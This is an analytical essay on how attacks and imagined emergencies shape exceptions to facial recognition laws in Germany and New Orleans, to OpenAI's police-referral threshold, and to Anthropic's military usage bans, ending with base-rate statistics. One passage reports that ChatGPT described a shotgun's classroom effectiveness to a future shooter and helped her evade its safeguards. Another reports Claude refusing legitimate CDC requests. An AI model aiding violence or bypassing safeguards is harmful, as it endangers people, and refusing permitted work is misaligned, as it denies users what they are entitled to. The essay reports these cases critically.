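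EDRi wrote in May 2024 that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and feared that the Act would become a blueprint for allowing it. It also saw strong support in Austria and Germany for keeping the exceptions out of national law. Germany has since proved more divided, and police in Frankfurt already use the technology under a state law. Governments must notify the Commission of their rules within 30 days of adopting them, so those notifications are the best source for how many countries have allowed it.

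National legislators therefore face the choice that the EU's negotiators faced in 2023, but without a total ban as a bargaining position. They can also act at any time, including the week after a murder or a bombing in their own country. The clause's history in Brussels includes no such event, so it is a poor test of whether a sudden attack can change the rules.

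## Police facial recognition rules changed after an attack

After attacks on crowds in Germany and New Orleans, politicians proposed wider facial recognition powers for the police. Officials in both places had already wanted similar powers.

### Solingen and the power to search the internet

Before 2024, German police could compare a wanted person's photograph only with pictures in their own databases, such as those they take of suspects in custody. They could not compare it with pictures on the internet, according to *Biometrischer Abgleich mit Bildern aus dem Internet* (2026), a legal opinion by the German parliament's research service. Private citizens could do so through companies such as PimEyes, although European data protection authorities consider such services unlawful.

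In February 2024 Berlin police arrested Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group that disbanded in 1998. She had been in hiding for more than thirty years, and police wanted her for a series of armed robberies. Months earlier, a journalist had put her old wanted pictures into PimEyes and quickly found recent photographs of her at a Berlin capoeira club. Police representatives asked why officers weren't allowed to do the same. By early August the interior ministry had drafted a law that would let federal investigators search the internet for matches to a face.

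On 23 August a Syrian asylum seeker stabbed three people to death and wounded eight at a street festival in Solingen, in western Germany. Islamic State claimed responsibility. Within a week the government announced a "security package", which included the internet search. The ministry already wanted this power, having drafted it before the attack, but the attack probably explains why the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, acted so quickly. It passed the package on 18 October, eight weeks after the attack.

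The package consisted of two bills. The one on police powers needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, and failed there on the same day. Several states led by Christian Democrats, who were in opposition nationally, objected that it didn't go far enough. The other bill didn't need the Bundesrat's consent and became law. It lets the migration office compare photographs of asylum seekers who have no valid identity papers with pictures on the internet. So the first new face-matching power after Solingen applied to people not suspected of a crime. It would not have stopped the Solingen attacker, because the authorities already knew who he was. They had tried to send him back to Bulgaria in 2023, but he wasn't in his accommodation when they came for him.

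The police power would not have helped much in Solingen either. Police weren't looking for the man before the attack, so they had no reason to search for his face, and he gave himself up within about a day afterwards. An internet search might have been more useful if he had fled abroad, and it might also help police identify an attacker's accomplices. But searching with a suspect's picture mainly helps police solve crimes, while the politicians who promoted the package promised to prevent them.

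The Klette case is a much better argument for the power, since such a search did find her. But the journalist's pictures did not lead to her arrest, which police attributed to a tip from the public. Two men wanted with her remained at large after the arrest, although anyone could have run the same search on them. We can't judge how often the method works from one famous success, because searches that find nobody don't make the news.

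The next coalition, of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, revived the idea. In June 2025 the interior ministry wrote two new drafts, this time putting everything that needed the Bundesrat's consent into the second. Under these drafts, police could use the search to find suspects, contacts, victims and witnesses. In June 2026, 21 months after the Solingen attack, the part for criminal investigations was still a bill, and the Bundesrat's *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), a set of committee recommendations, proposed changes to it.

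### Does the AI Act forbid the search?

The AI Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping (automated copying) of pictures from the internet or surveillance footage. Unlike the ban on live facial recognition, this ban has no exceptions for abducted children or terrorist attacks.

A technical report commissioned by AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, found that police could not search the internet for a face without a database. Software that began looking only once police had a picture would have to visit websites, download the images, make a template of each face, compare it with the suspect's and then delete it. Covering the whole internet this way would take months or years, and the internet would have changed in the meantime. The Bundestag's research service consulted three more experts, who agreed.

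The AlgorithmWatch report concluded that the German plans would therefore break EU law. The research service thought this too sweeping, because the ban applies only if three conditions hold at once:

- There has to be a facial recognition database, and the service concluded that the search would need one.
- The scraping has to be untargeted. The German drafts require a suspicion based on facts before police compare a face, but somebody has to collect the pictures before any comparison can happen. If police collected everything they could find, the scraping would probably be untargeted. If they built a new database for each case, limited to a defined group of people, it would not be. The service doubted that this would be practical, since it would be slow and would give up much of the breadth that makes the search attractive.
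- An AI system has to do the scraping. Ordinary software can download pictures without any AI, and in that case the ban would not apply.

The last condition leaves a surprisingly large gap. A woman whose holiday photographs end up in a police database is no better off if the program that copied them didn't use AI. However, the research service considered only the AI Act, and said that data protection law and fundamental rights raise separate questions.

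The EU's Court of Justice counts terrorism among the threats to national security, so the Act's national security exclusion could cover a face search that police used only against terrorists. The threat of terrorism had made the proposed power popular, but the ministry's drafts also covered ordinary criminal investigations and the identification of asylum seekers, so the research service concluded that the exclusion wasn't available.

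### Live recognition at German stations

The security package covered facial recognition searches made after the event. Germany's federal police, who guard railways, airports and borders, separately gained the live recognition that the AI Act restricts.

In January 2026 the federal police's station cameras used no AI. The federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office applied facial recognition only to recorded footage in serious criminal cases, according to the Bundesregierung's *Rechtsgrundlagen, Einsatzpraxis und Kontrollmechanismen polizeilicher Überwachungstechnologien* (2026), the federal government's answer to parliamentary questions. The government had long said that it would propose a specific law before introducing intelligent video surveillance permanently. Ordinary station cameras helped the federal police solve 12,124 crimes in 2025.

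The government's bill to replace the federal police law of 1994 did not originally include live facial recognition. The Bundestag's interior committee heard six experts at a public hearing on 26 January 2026. Members from the governing parties then added the power through an amendment, which the committee adopted on 8 July, according to its report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The whole chamber voted on the bill two days later.

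That vote did not settle whether the bill had passed, because it needed a majority of all members, not just of those present, and nobody had established whether it had one. taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026) reported the next day that the Bundestag had passed the law, which was eleven weeks too early. The Bundestag voted again on 25 September, without a debate, according to Hausding's *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The bill needed 316 votes, and this time it received 322, with 134 against and 118 abstentions, according to abgeordnetenwatch's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes*. The Bundesrat also approved it, according to Abendzeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

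The new clause is narrower than the AI Act would have allowed:

| | AI Act | German federal police |
|---|---|---|
| Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation | Specific victims | Specific victims |
| Missing people | Any missing person | Specific people, if there is enough evidence of an urgent danger to their life or of serious harm to their health |
| Threats to life | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety | Whoever is responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life, or to the existence or security of the country or a state |
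| Terrorism | A genuine threat of an attack that is present or foreseeable | People who, on specific facts, seem likely to commit a terrorist offence within a foreseeable period |
| Suspects in past crimes | 16 types of crime | Not included |

The clearest improvement is in the missing-persons row. A violent husband who reported his wife missing would also have to persuade a court that she was in danger, though he might do so by saying she was suicidal. The phrase about the security of the country is less reassuring because it could cover a plot that threatened nobody's life. That might go beyond what the AI Act permits unless the case counted as national security.

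A court has to authorise each search for a named or otherwise specified person, for up to 72 hours at a time, and it can extend the order repeatedly. The watchlist therefore contains only people for whom there is an order, unlike London's lists of thousands. In an emergency, senior police officials can start the search themselves but have to apply to the court within 24 hours. Two trained officers must check each match separately, or one if there is no time. The police also have to log the number of false alerts, tell the data protection commissioner about every application, and help a scientific institution evaluate the power. The evaluation period starts only two years after the first system goes into operation, and a poor result wouldn't end the power automatically.

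This clause is hard to attribute to one event. In its report, the committee explains the clause mainly by showing how it complies with the AI Act. A resolution that the committee recommended alongside the bill instead describes theft, robbery and vandalism at stations, and cites more than 5,600 violent offences there and on trains in 2025. In the July debate, the interior ministry defended live recognition as a way to keep stations and airports safe (Bundesregierung, *Bulletin Nr. 72-2*, 2026). The Social Democrats said that the law would make stations safer (SPD-Fraktion, *Das Bundespolizeigesetz bekommt einen lange überfälligen Modernisierungsschub*, 2026).

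The clause was justified by common offences but covers rare situations, the opposite of what critics of vivid cases usually fear. Police can't put a known pickpocket on the watchlist, or a man wanted for punching a conductor, so live recognition will do very little about most of the 5,600 offences. Another new clause is much more relevant to them. It lets software look for weapons or for movements that suggest an assault, without identifying anyone. Hesse already has a partly comparable state law.

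The power to use live facial recognition does not fit either of the 2024 events well. The Solingen festival was on a town square, where state police are in charge, and the attacker was not on record as an extremist, so there would have been no specific facts to justify putting him on a watchlist. Klette was wanted for old crimes, which the clause does not cover, so police could not have used live recognition at stations to find her unless she had also posed an urgent danger or seemed about to commit a terrorist offence.

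### New Orleans and the cameras already running

New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising steeply, the city council allowed them to use it to investigate specified violent crimes. Officers could send a picture of a suspect to a state analysis centre, where examiners searched for a match, and the department had to report its use to the council. Police still could not use the technology to track people in public places.

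A real increase in common crimes therefore prompted the 2022 exceptions, which makes them closer to a response to base rates than anything that followed Solingen. Politico reported in 2023 that police had made 19 requests between October 2022 and August 2023, of which the centre completed 15. Nine of those produced no match, three of the six matches were wrong, and the searches led to one arrest. All but one of the 15 concerned a Black suspect. These numbers are too small to establish the system's accuracy, but they suggest that the exceptions weren't doing much to reduce violence.

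On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into the crowds on Bourbon Street in New Orleans and killed 14 people. In May, the Washington Post reported that the city's police had been receiving live facial recognition alerts for about two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit with cameras around the city. When a camera recognised someone on the non-profit's watchlist, software sent the person's location to officers' phones. The Post linked the alerts to at least 34 arrests, some of them for non-violent offences. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April while the department considered whether they were legal.

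The council then considered a draft ordinance to allow police to use live facial recognition. Supporters cited the Bourbon Street attack and the escape of ten prisoners from the city jail in May, after which Project NOLA's cameras had spotted some of the fugitives. The alerts had begun well before the attack, so the draft was at least partly an attempt to legalise an existing practice.

New Orleans is an unusually direct test of whether the power would have helped, because the system was running on the night of the attack. It didn't stop the driver, who was not wanted by police. Facial recognition can't pick out a stranger with no record who intends to kill people. He had visited the city twice in the months before and filmed the French Quarter, but nobody had reason to put him on a watchlist then either. Better street barriers would have been a more relevant precaution, since the city was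 replacing its old ones at the time and he drove around a police car blocking the road.

The FBI at first suspected that the attacker had accomplices, but video of him placing the coolers that held his bombs helped show that he had acted alone. Investigators didn't need live alerts for that, and the 2022 exceptions already allowed police to search for a suspect's face after a violent crime.

The jailbreak is a much better case for live recognition. Police knew whom they were looking for, had good recent photographs, and had reason to think some of the men were still nearby. An exception limited to escaped prisoners would have covered it. The 34 arrests are harder to assess without knowing how many people the cameras scanned, how many alerts were false, and how many of the 34 arrests police would soon have made anyway.

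### Attacks that changed no law

Case reports like the ones from Germany and New Orleans are nearly useless for estimating how often attacks change the law. If twenty cities suffered an attack and two of them then loosened their rules on facial recognition, someone collecting examples of loosened rules would find an attack before each one and might never hear about the other eighteen cities. Case reports are better at showing how the rules changed, including who had a draft ready and whether the new power fitted the attack.

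In a large country, the fact that a law followed an attack can be weak evidence that the attack caused it. Between the Solingen attack and the final vote on the federal police law, attackers drove cars into crowds in Magdeburg and Munich, and a woman stabbed more than a dozen people at Hamburg's main railway station. If attacks that dominate the national news happen at random about twice a year, a law passed on an arbitrary date has roughly a 63% chance of coming within six months after one.

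The failure of the police powers bill in October 2024 is one counterexample. The Bundesrat blocked it even though the attack was recent and the Bundestag had already passed it. However, the states that blocked the bill wanted it to go further, and the next government brought the same idea back within a year.

An earlier German proposal fits the description better. In August 2016, weeks after Islamist attacks in Würzburg and Ansbach, the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, called for facial recognition at railway stations and airports. The federal police tested it on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018, and the ministry later included the power in a draft federal police law. In January 2020 de Maizière's successor, Horst Seehofer, removed it after criticism from data protection advocates and from his coalition partners, the Social Democrats. A study that counted only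 new laws would have recorded nothing for those years, and one that ended in 2020 would have counted the proposal as a failure, although the Bundestag approved a narrower version in 2026.

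## Exceptions to AI companies' limits argued from a shooting and an imagined missile attack

AI companies limit what customers may do with their systems and what the companies themselves do with customers' conversations, and governments sometimes want exceptions. On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, why it hadn't warned police about a user who went on to kill eight people. On the same day the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, until Friday to drop its bans on two military uses. The Canadian ministers were arguing from a massacre two weeks earlier, while Hegseth's officials had argued partly from a missile attack they had imagined.

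### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before killing herself, according to the broadcaster DW. Police believe she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

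OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The company's vice president of global policy wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, that an automated system had flagged the account and human reviewers had then considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). They banned her but found no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

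The limit in this case protects privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and violent thoughts, and most don't expect the company to pass any of it on. The exception allows disclosure to prevent serious harm. Canada's federal privacy law already lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. But that provision doesn't require disclosure, so the outcome depended on OpenAI's own threshold for disclosure.

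That threshold is now lower. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. The new test is harder to apply consistently, because two reviewers reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether the user had named a target but could easily disagree about whether an angry teenager was a potential risk.

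O'Leary's letter came 16 days after the shooting, but she said OpenAI had started working with experts on the criteria "several months ago". The shooting therefore didn't start the revision, although it almost certainly prompted the letter and its promises.

Carrier Management (2026) reported that ministers had told OpenAI to improve its safety protocols quickly or face legislation. According to Daily Sabah's *Canada warns OpenAI to boost safety or face gov't action*, Solomon wanted to make sure that "if any company has that opportunity, they would escalate further". Taken literally, that goal sets no threshold for escalating, because a company has the opportunity to call the police about every account it flags.

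O'Leary promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria with the government's help, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically review the automated systems' thresholds. She also promised better detection of banned users who return and some transparency about referrals. These commitments were voluntary, so the company could abandon them unless Canada wrote them into law.

### Harmless users and the police

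The letter contains no figures for how many accounts OpenAI flagged for violence, how many it referred to police, or what police found. Without them, it is very hard to tell whether the looser rule is a good one. Here is an invented example in which the company flags 100,000 accounts a year, and 10 of them belong to people who will attack someone:

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
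| Harmless users referred | 100 (0.1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Share of referrals that are future attackers | 1 in 26 | 1 in 251 |

With these numbers, the loose rule finds four more attackers and sends police about 1,900 more reports on people who would never have hurt anyone. Many people would accept that if police could stop the four. They might not if police had too many reports to look at any of them properly, or if users in distress stopped talking about violent thoughts once they knew police might read what they wrote.

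The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows only that the strict rule missed at least one attacker. It doesn't show how many harmless users typed similar things, because someone who did so last June and has harmed no one since doesn't appear in the news. OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account doesn't show this either, because a rule that referred everybody would also refer that account.

The case also suggests remedies that don't involve calling the police. After the shooting, OpenAI discovered that Van Rootselaar had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. In September 2026 an American journalist published what he reported were some of her conversations. In one, the chatbot vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026).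 The journalist also concluded that ChatGPT had taught her how to get around its own safeguards (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). If the conversations are genuine, a chatbot that refused to discuss the subject would have been a more direct improvement than a looser referral rule, with little or no loss of privacy for other users.

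### From a permission to a duty

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September the province sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn police after flagging the conversations, and alleged that the company never delivered the reforms it had promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

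If the province wins on that ground, companies could be required to disclose rather than merely allowed to. California has a famous precedent for such a duty, and judges created it while deciding a case about one murder. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, and he killed her about two months later.

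A duty to report suits a therapist, who knows each patient, better than a company with hundreds of millions of users. It would also give the company a strong reason to report too much. The families of a killer's victims can sue over a missed warning, while a harmless user visited by the police may never learn why they came and would struggle to prove much damage. Officials who fear blame have a similar reason to prefer broad exceptions.

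But a policy of reporting nobody until the company sees a complete plan is also unattractive. Few people would defend a teacher who read a pupil's detailed fantasies about a massacre and told nobody because the pupil hadn't chosen a date.

### The missile question

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

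Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December the under secretary Emil Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help because of its ban on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. Anthropic's spokesman called this "patently false" and said that every version of the contract it had proposed would have allowed missile defence.

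The story changed a little in later accounts. In a Washington Post report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), the threat was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting was in January. A defense official paraphrased Amodei's answer as "You could call us and we'd work it out." Anthropic denied that too. In March, Michael declared in court that the meeting was on 4 December, and that Anthropic's leaders had said the department "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's limits. The part of his statement that the judge quoted doesn't mention missiles.

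Both sides could be partly right. Anthropic might have offered a written exception for missile defence and also suggested a phone call for emergencies the contract didn't foresee, and an already annoyed listener might have remembered only the phone call. The two sides emailed each other draft contract terms from December to March, so the drafts are better evidence of what Anthropic offered than anyone's memory of the meeting. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that the emails released by the court show the two sides fighting over limits on the technology rather than access to it.

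### A narrow exception or a general permission

Phoning a supplier is a bad procedure when missiles are minutes away. A contract could instead follow the EU's emergency rule for facial recognition and let the military act first and report afterwards. The Pentagon has itself written exceptions for fast attacks. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons did not require senior review for some human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle.

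If Anthropic did offer to allow missile defence, the missile scenario could not justify any further exceptions. The department wanted the bans removed entirely. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Albergotti. This is the department's best argument, because nobody can list every emergency in advance, and an officer who has to wonder whether a supplier's contract covers the next order may hesitate at the worst time. But the argument is about emergencies nobody has thought of, and a missile attack is not one of them.

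The missile story also had no bearing on the ban on the government using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, yet the department's wording would have removed both bans.

The department's demand probably came before the missile story. It asked for "all lawful uses" when talks on a new deployment began, and in January Hegseth ordered similar wording to be added to every contract for AI services. Officials already wanted this general permission, just as the German government had drafted police powers before the Solingen attack. According to a person familiar with the talks, Michael thought that the government, rather than technology firms, should have the final say over how it used AI, an argument that doesn't depend on a missile attack.

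Like the ticking-bomb story, the missile story removes uncertainty by assuming that Claude could stop the missile, that the military's ordinary defences couldn't, that engineers had already connected Claude to weapons that could shoot it down, and that nobody had cleared the use with Anthropic beforehand. The last two assumptions are hard to believe together, because connecting a language model to missile defences and testing the result would take months, which is plenty of time to agree on terms with Anthropic.

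The contract couldn't have stopped the military either. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, or see what the department asks it. An officer who used Claude against the missile without calling anyone would have risked a dispute with Anthropic. The model's own training might have been a bigger obstacle, since a model can refuse a request even if the contract permits it.

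### Two court rulings

On 27 February, after Amodei refused the department's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Three days earlier, he had threatened to do nearly the opposite by declaring Anthropic essential to national security and compelling it to supply Claude without the limits.

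Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that the limits built into Claude and the unsettled contract gave the department grounds to doubt whether it could rely on the model in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat a contractor's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still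 open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

Neither ruling depended on whether the bans needed an exception. But Lin looked for evidence to support Michael's claim that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in military decisions. She found none in the record except the usage limits, and noted that Michael had based the phrase on what he heard at the December meeting.

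Albergotti also cites an argument from the legal publication Lawfare that Congress should set these rules, rather than a defense secretary negotiating with the head of a start-up. A statute would apply to every supplier, and legislators would have to defend its exceptions in public, though Congress might be no better at judging rare threats.

### What a real case can prove

Either kind of story can expose a gap in a rule. If a ban would stop the military from shooting down a missile, somebody should change the ban, even if the missile is imaginary. Lawyers routinely test draft contracts against imagined cases.

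A real case can be more informative than an imagined one because people can investigate it. The Tumbler Ridge inquiries found the second account and the reported conversations, which complicate the story that one phone call would have saved eight people. Nobody can investigate the imagined missile attack, and the argument stayed the same when the description of the missile changed from hypersonic to intercontinental in three days.

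But the real case, unlike the invented one, has a selection problem. The public heard about Van Rootselaar's account because of the shooting, and people who know about the shooting tend to see it as foreseeable. The reviewers who read her account in June 2025 didn't know what would happen, and hers was one flagged account among others.

The real cases in the dispute with Anthropic were much less dramatic. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. In another case, apparently involving the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, an Anthropic employee's question to the contractor Palantir alarmed a Palantir executive, who told the Pentagon. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.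 The first case is modest evidence that safeguards can get in the way of legitimate government work. The second suggests that the Pentagon had some reason to worry about a supplier second-guessing an operation, though Anthropic did nothing to stop this one.

Neither side is reported to have estimated the probability of the missile attack. When the question came up, no country had ever launched an intercontinental missile at the United States, so there were no past attacks on which to base an estimate. The department could more usefully have counted how many times Anthropic's two bans had blocked a lawful operation. The California court mentions no such occasion in its account of the facts.

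## How often the named threats occur, and what that means for scanning a crowd

Police count missing children and terrorist attacks, the threats people name most often when they argue for facial recognition exceptions, whereas the Pentagon had no past missile attacks to count. The police counts have large gaps, but they are good enough to estimate what would happen if police scanned a crowd for one child or one dangerous man.

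### What counts as a missing child

German police recorded 19,253 cases of missing children in 2025 and resolved 18,509, about 96%, according to Bernama's *More Than 1,900 Children Listed As Missing In Germany, Police Say* (2026). Most cases involved a parent who had taken the child, a repeat runaway, or an unaccompanied young refugee. Police feared in only a very small share of cases that an accident or crime had left the child helpless or dead.

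That count stops at age 13. Police also received reports of about 87,900 missing teenagers aged 14 to 17, according to *Missing Children Statistics*, a web page by the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children. So a politician could truthfully say that either 19,000 or 107,000 children went missing in Germany in 2025, depending on whether the count includes 14- to 17-year-olds.

*Missing children in the European Union* (Cancedda, Day and colleagues, 2013), a study for the European Commission, found that French police recorded between 46,000 and 52,000 runaways a year from 2008 to 2012. These made up more than 95% of all French reports of missing children.

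Most countries also count disappearances rather than children. In the United Kingdom, police recorded 196,645 incidents in 2023–24, but these involved 66,665 children, an average of about three each. Police experts told Cancedda and colleagues that a persistent runaway can account for 30 or 40 incidents a year.

Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. For 2012, France reported 50,326 cases and Italy 5,513, although their populations are similar, and Cancedda and colleagues could not explain the gap. In 2011 Hungary had 852 cases for every 100,000 children, while the Netherlands, Greece, Spain and Cyprus had between 6 and 35. The true rates of disappearance surely didn't differ that much. The Dutch figures came from a national office that received only urgent cases, which probably explains much of the gap between Hungary and the Netherlands.

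Hotline data cover fewer children in more detail. Missing Children Europe (2026), a federation that coordinates hotlines for missing children, reported 7,881 cases from 22 countries in 2025, of which 58% were runaways. In its previous year's report, *Figures and Trends 2024*, 69% of 5,380 children had run away, 19% had been abducted by a parent, and 53 children, or 1%, were victims of criminal abduction. Families choose whether to call a hotline, so these children may not be typical of those reported to police.

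These figures are easy to misread. The Euronews article *How many children go missing in Europe every year* (Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz, 2025) reported that the hotlines had received more than 124,000 reports of missing children in 2024. That was the number of calls, messages and other contacts, and the hotlines opened 6,132 new cases.

Runaways may be in danger. At the fourteen hotlines that recorded this information, 64% of runaways had suffered violence or abuse before or while they were missing. Police have good reason to look for these children, but a camera that helps officers find a girl who fled a violent home might also help return her to it.

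### Children taken by strangers

There is no reliable count of kidnappings by strangers for the EU. Missing Children Europe puts criminal abductions at less than 0.5% of child disappearances, but many police forces don't separate them from abductions by parents.

The United States has better estimates because Congress ordered regular national studies. Researchers use the term "stereotypical kidnapping" for the crime most people imagine. A stranger or slight acquaintance takes or holds a child, and also keeps the child overnight, moves them at least 50 miles, demands a ransom, intends to keep them permanently, or kills them. In *Child Victims of Stereotypical Kidnappings Known to Law Enforcement in 2011*, Wolak, Finkelhor and Sedlak estimated from a survey of police agencies that there were 105 victims in a year, with a margin of error running from 40 to 165. Police recovered 92% alive, compared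 with 57% in 1997.

The estimate is old, rests on only 46 actual victims, and leaves out kidnappings that police never heard about. But even if the true number were ten times higher, there would be only about a thousand such kidnappings a year, compared with the roughly 305,000 reports of missing children that police now file annually. More than half of the victims were aged 12 to 17 and about a quarter were under six, so most were older than the toddler lawmakers may have in mind.

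The count is much higher under a wider definition. *Nonfamily Abducted Children*, an earlier study in the same series, estimated that people outside the family abducted 58,200 children in a year, of whom 115 were victims of stereotypical kidnappings. The larger number includes cases in which someone used force to hold a child in an isolated place for an hour. Nearly half of all the victims were sexually assaulted. Most of the abductions ended too quickly for police to set up cameras and search a crowd.

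### Terrorist attacks

EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, according to the *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026), an annual report by Europol, the EU's police agency. Only ten countries reported any. Attackers carried out 22 of the attacks, police foiled 20 and three failed, according to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report warns of 'new phase' of terrorism hitting EU*. The attacks killed six people and injured 81, according to Defence24's *Europol and the new terrorism algorithm*.

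The annual total rose from 28 in 2022 to 120 in 2023, then fell to 58 in 2024 and 45 in 2025. Because the total varies so much, an average over several years is a better base rate than the latest figure. The average for these four years is about 63. The number of deaths is even harder to predict. Gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris on one night in November 2015, over twenty times the number of terrorism deaths in the EU in 2025.

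Europol counts only the violence that each country classifies as terrorism rather than extremism, so an arson attack might count in one country and not in another. The figure also omits tips that proved unfounded, although some of them could have given police grounds to invoke the AI Act's exception. The number of times police could legitimately search for a terrorist is therefore probably larger than 45, but nobody has published it.

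Most of the attacks and plots in 2025 involved people acting alone or in small groups, using simple methods. Police may never have heard of such people, as in New Orleans, in which case they can't put them on a watchlist.

### Where the 250,000 and the 76% came from

In a June 2023 statement, AMBER Alert Europe put its figure of 250,000 missing children a year next to the finding that 76% of abducted children found dead had been murdered within three hours. A reader could easily conclude that hundreds of thousands of children are in danger and that police have three hours to save most of them.

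Missing Children Europe's *Towards comparable and intersectional data on missing children in the European Union* (2025) describes the first figure as a rough estimate from the 2013 study by Cancedda and colleagues, and calls the data outdated. The national police counts in the study add up to about 240,000 cases for 2011. The United Kingdom supplied 91,230 of those, although only 29 of its police forces responded. Without the United Kingdom, which had left the EU by 2023, the total is about 149,000.

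However, 250,000 may be about right as a number of reports. Recent counts from Germany, France, Spain, Romania and Lithuania, plus eight months of Italian figures, add up to about 184,000, and the EU has 21 other members. AMBER Alert Europe's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says that 300,000 children go missing in Europe each year, which may also be about right if it counts reports. But most of these reports concern teenagers who ran away, sometimes the same teenager many times.

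The 76% figure comes from the United States. Hanfland, Keppel and Weis (1997), in *Case Management for Missing Children Homicide Investigation*, interviewed detectives about 621 murder victims in cases police had at first thought might be abductions. They found that 74% of the murdered children were dead within three hours. Brown, Keppel and colleagues (2006), in *Investigative Case Management for Missing Children Homicides*, added 175 solved cases. The new figure was 76%, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office's summary of that work, *2006 Child Abduction Murder Study*.

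The 76% covers only children who were killed, so it doesn't measure how likely a missing child is to be killed. We need to know how many missing children are abducted and murdered to connect it to the 250,000, but AMBER Alert Europe's statement doesn't include that number. Hanfland and colleagues estimated that the United States has about one such murder for every 10,000 reports of a missing child. If the same ratio held in the EU, 250,000 reports would include about 25 such murders, and 19 of those children would be dead within three hours.

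This estimate is rough because European police count reports differently and the American ratio is from the 1990s. Even if it is five times too low, about 95 children a year would be killed within three hours, not the 190,000 you get by taking 76% of 250,000.

### What remains of the argument

AMBER Alert Europe is right that speed matters in the rare cases when a stranger means to kill a child. In the 1997 study, 44% of the children were dead within an hour. But killings this quick also limit what any search can achieve. When the children were reported missing, 42% were already dead and 22% were definitely still alive. It's unclear when the others died. So a search that began as soon as police heard about the child could have helped between 22% and 58% of them.

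In 60% of the cases, more than two hours passed before anyone told the police. Brown and colleagues therefore advise parents to call immediately, which costs nothing and requires no cameras. More than half of the abductions happened within three city blocks of the child's home, so a camera at a railway station would often be in the wrong place.

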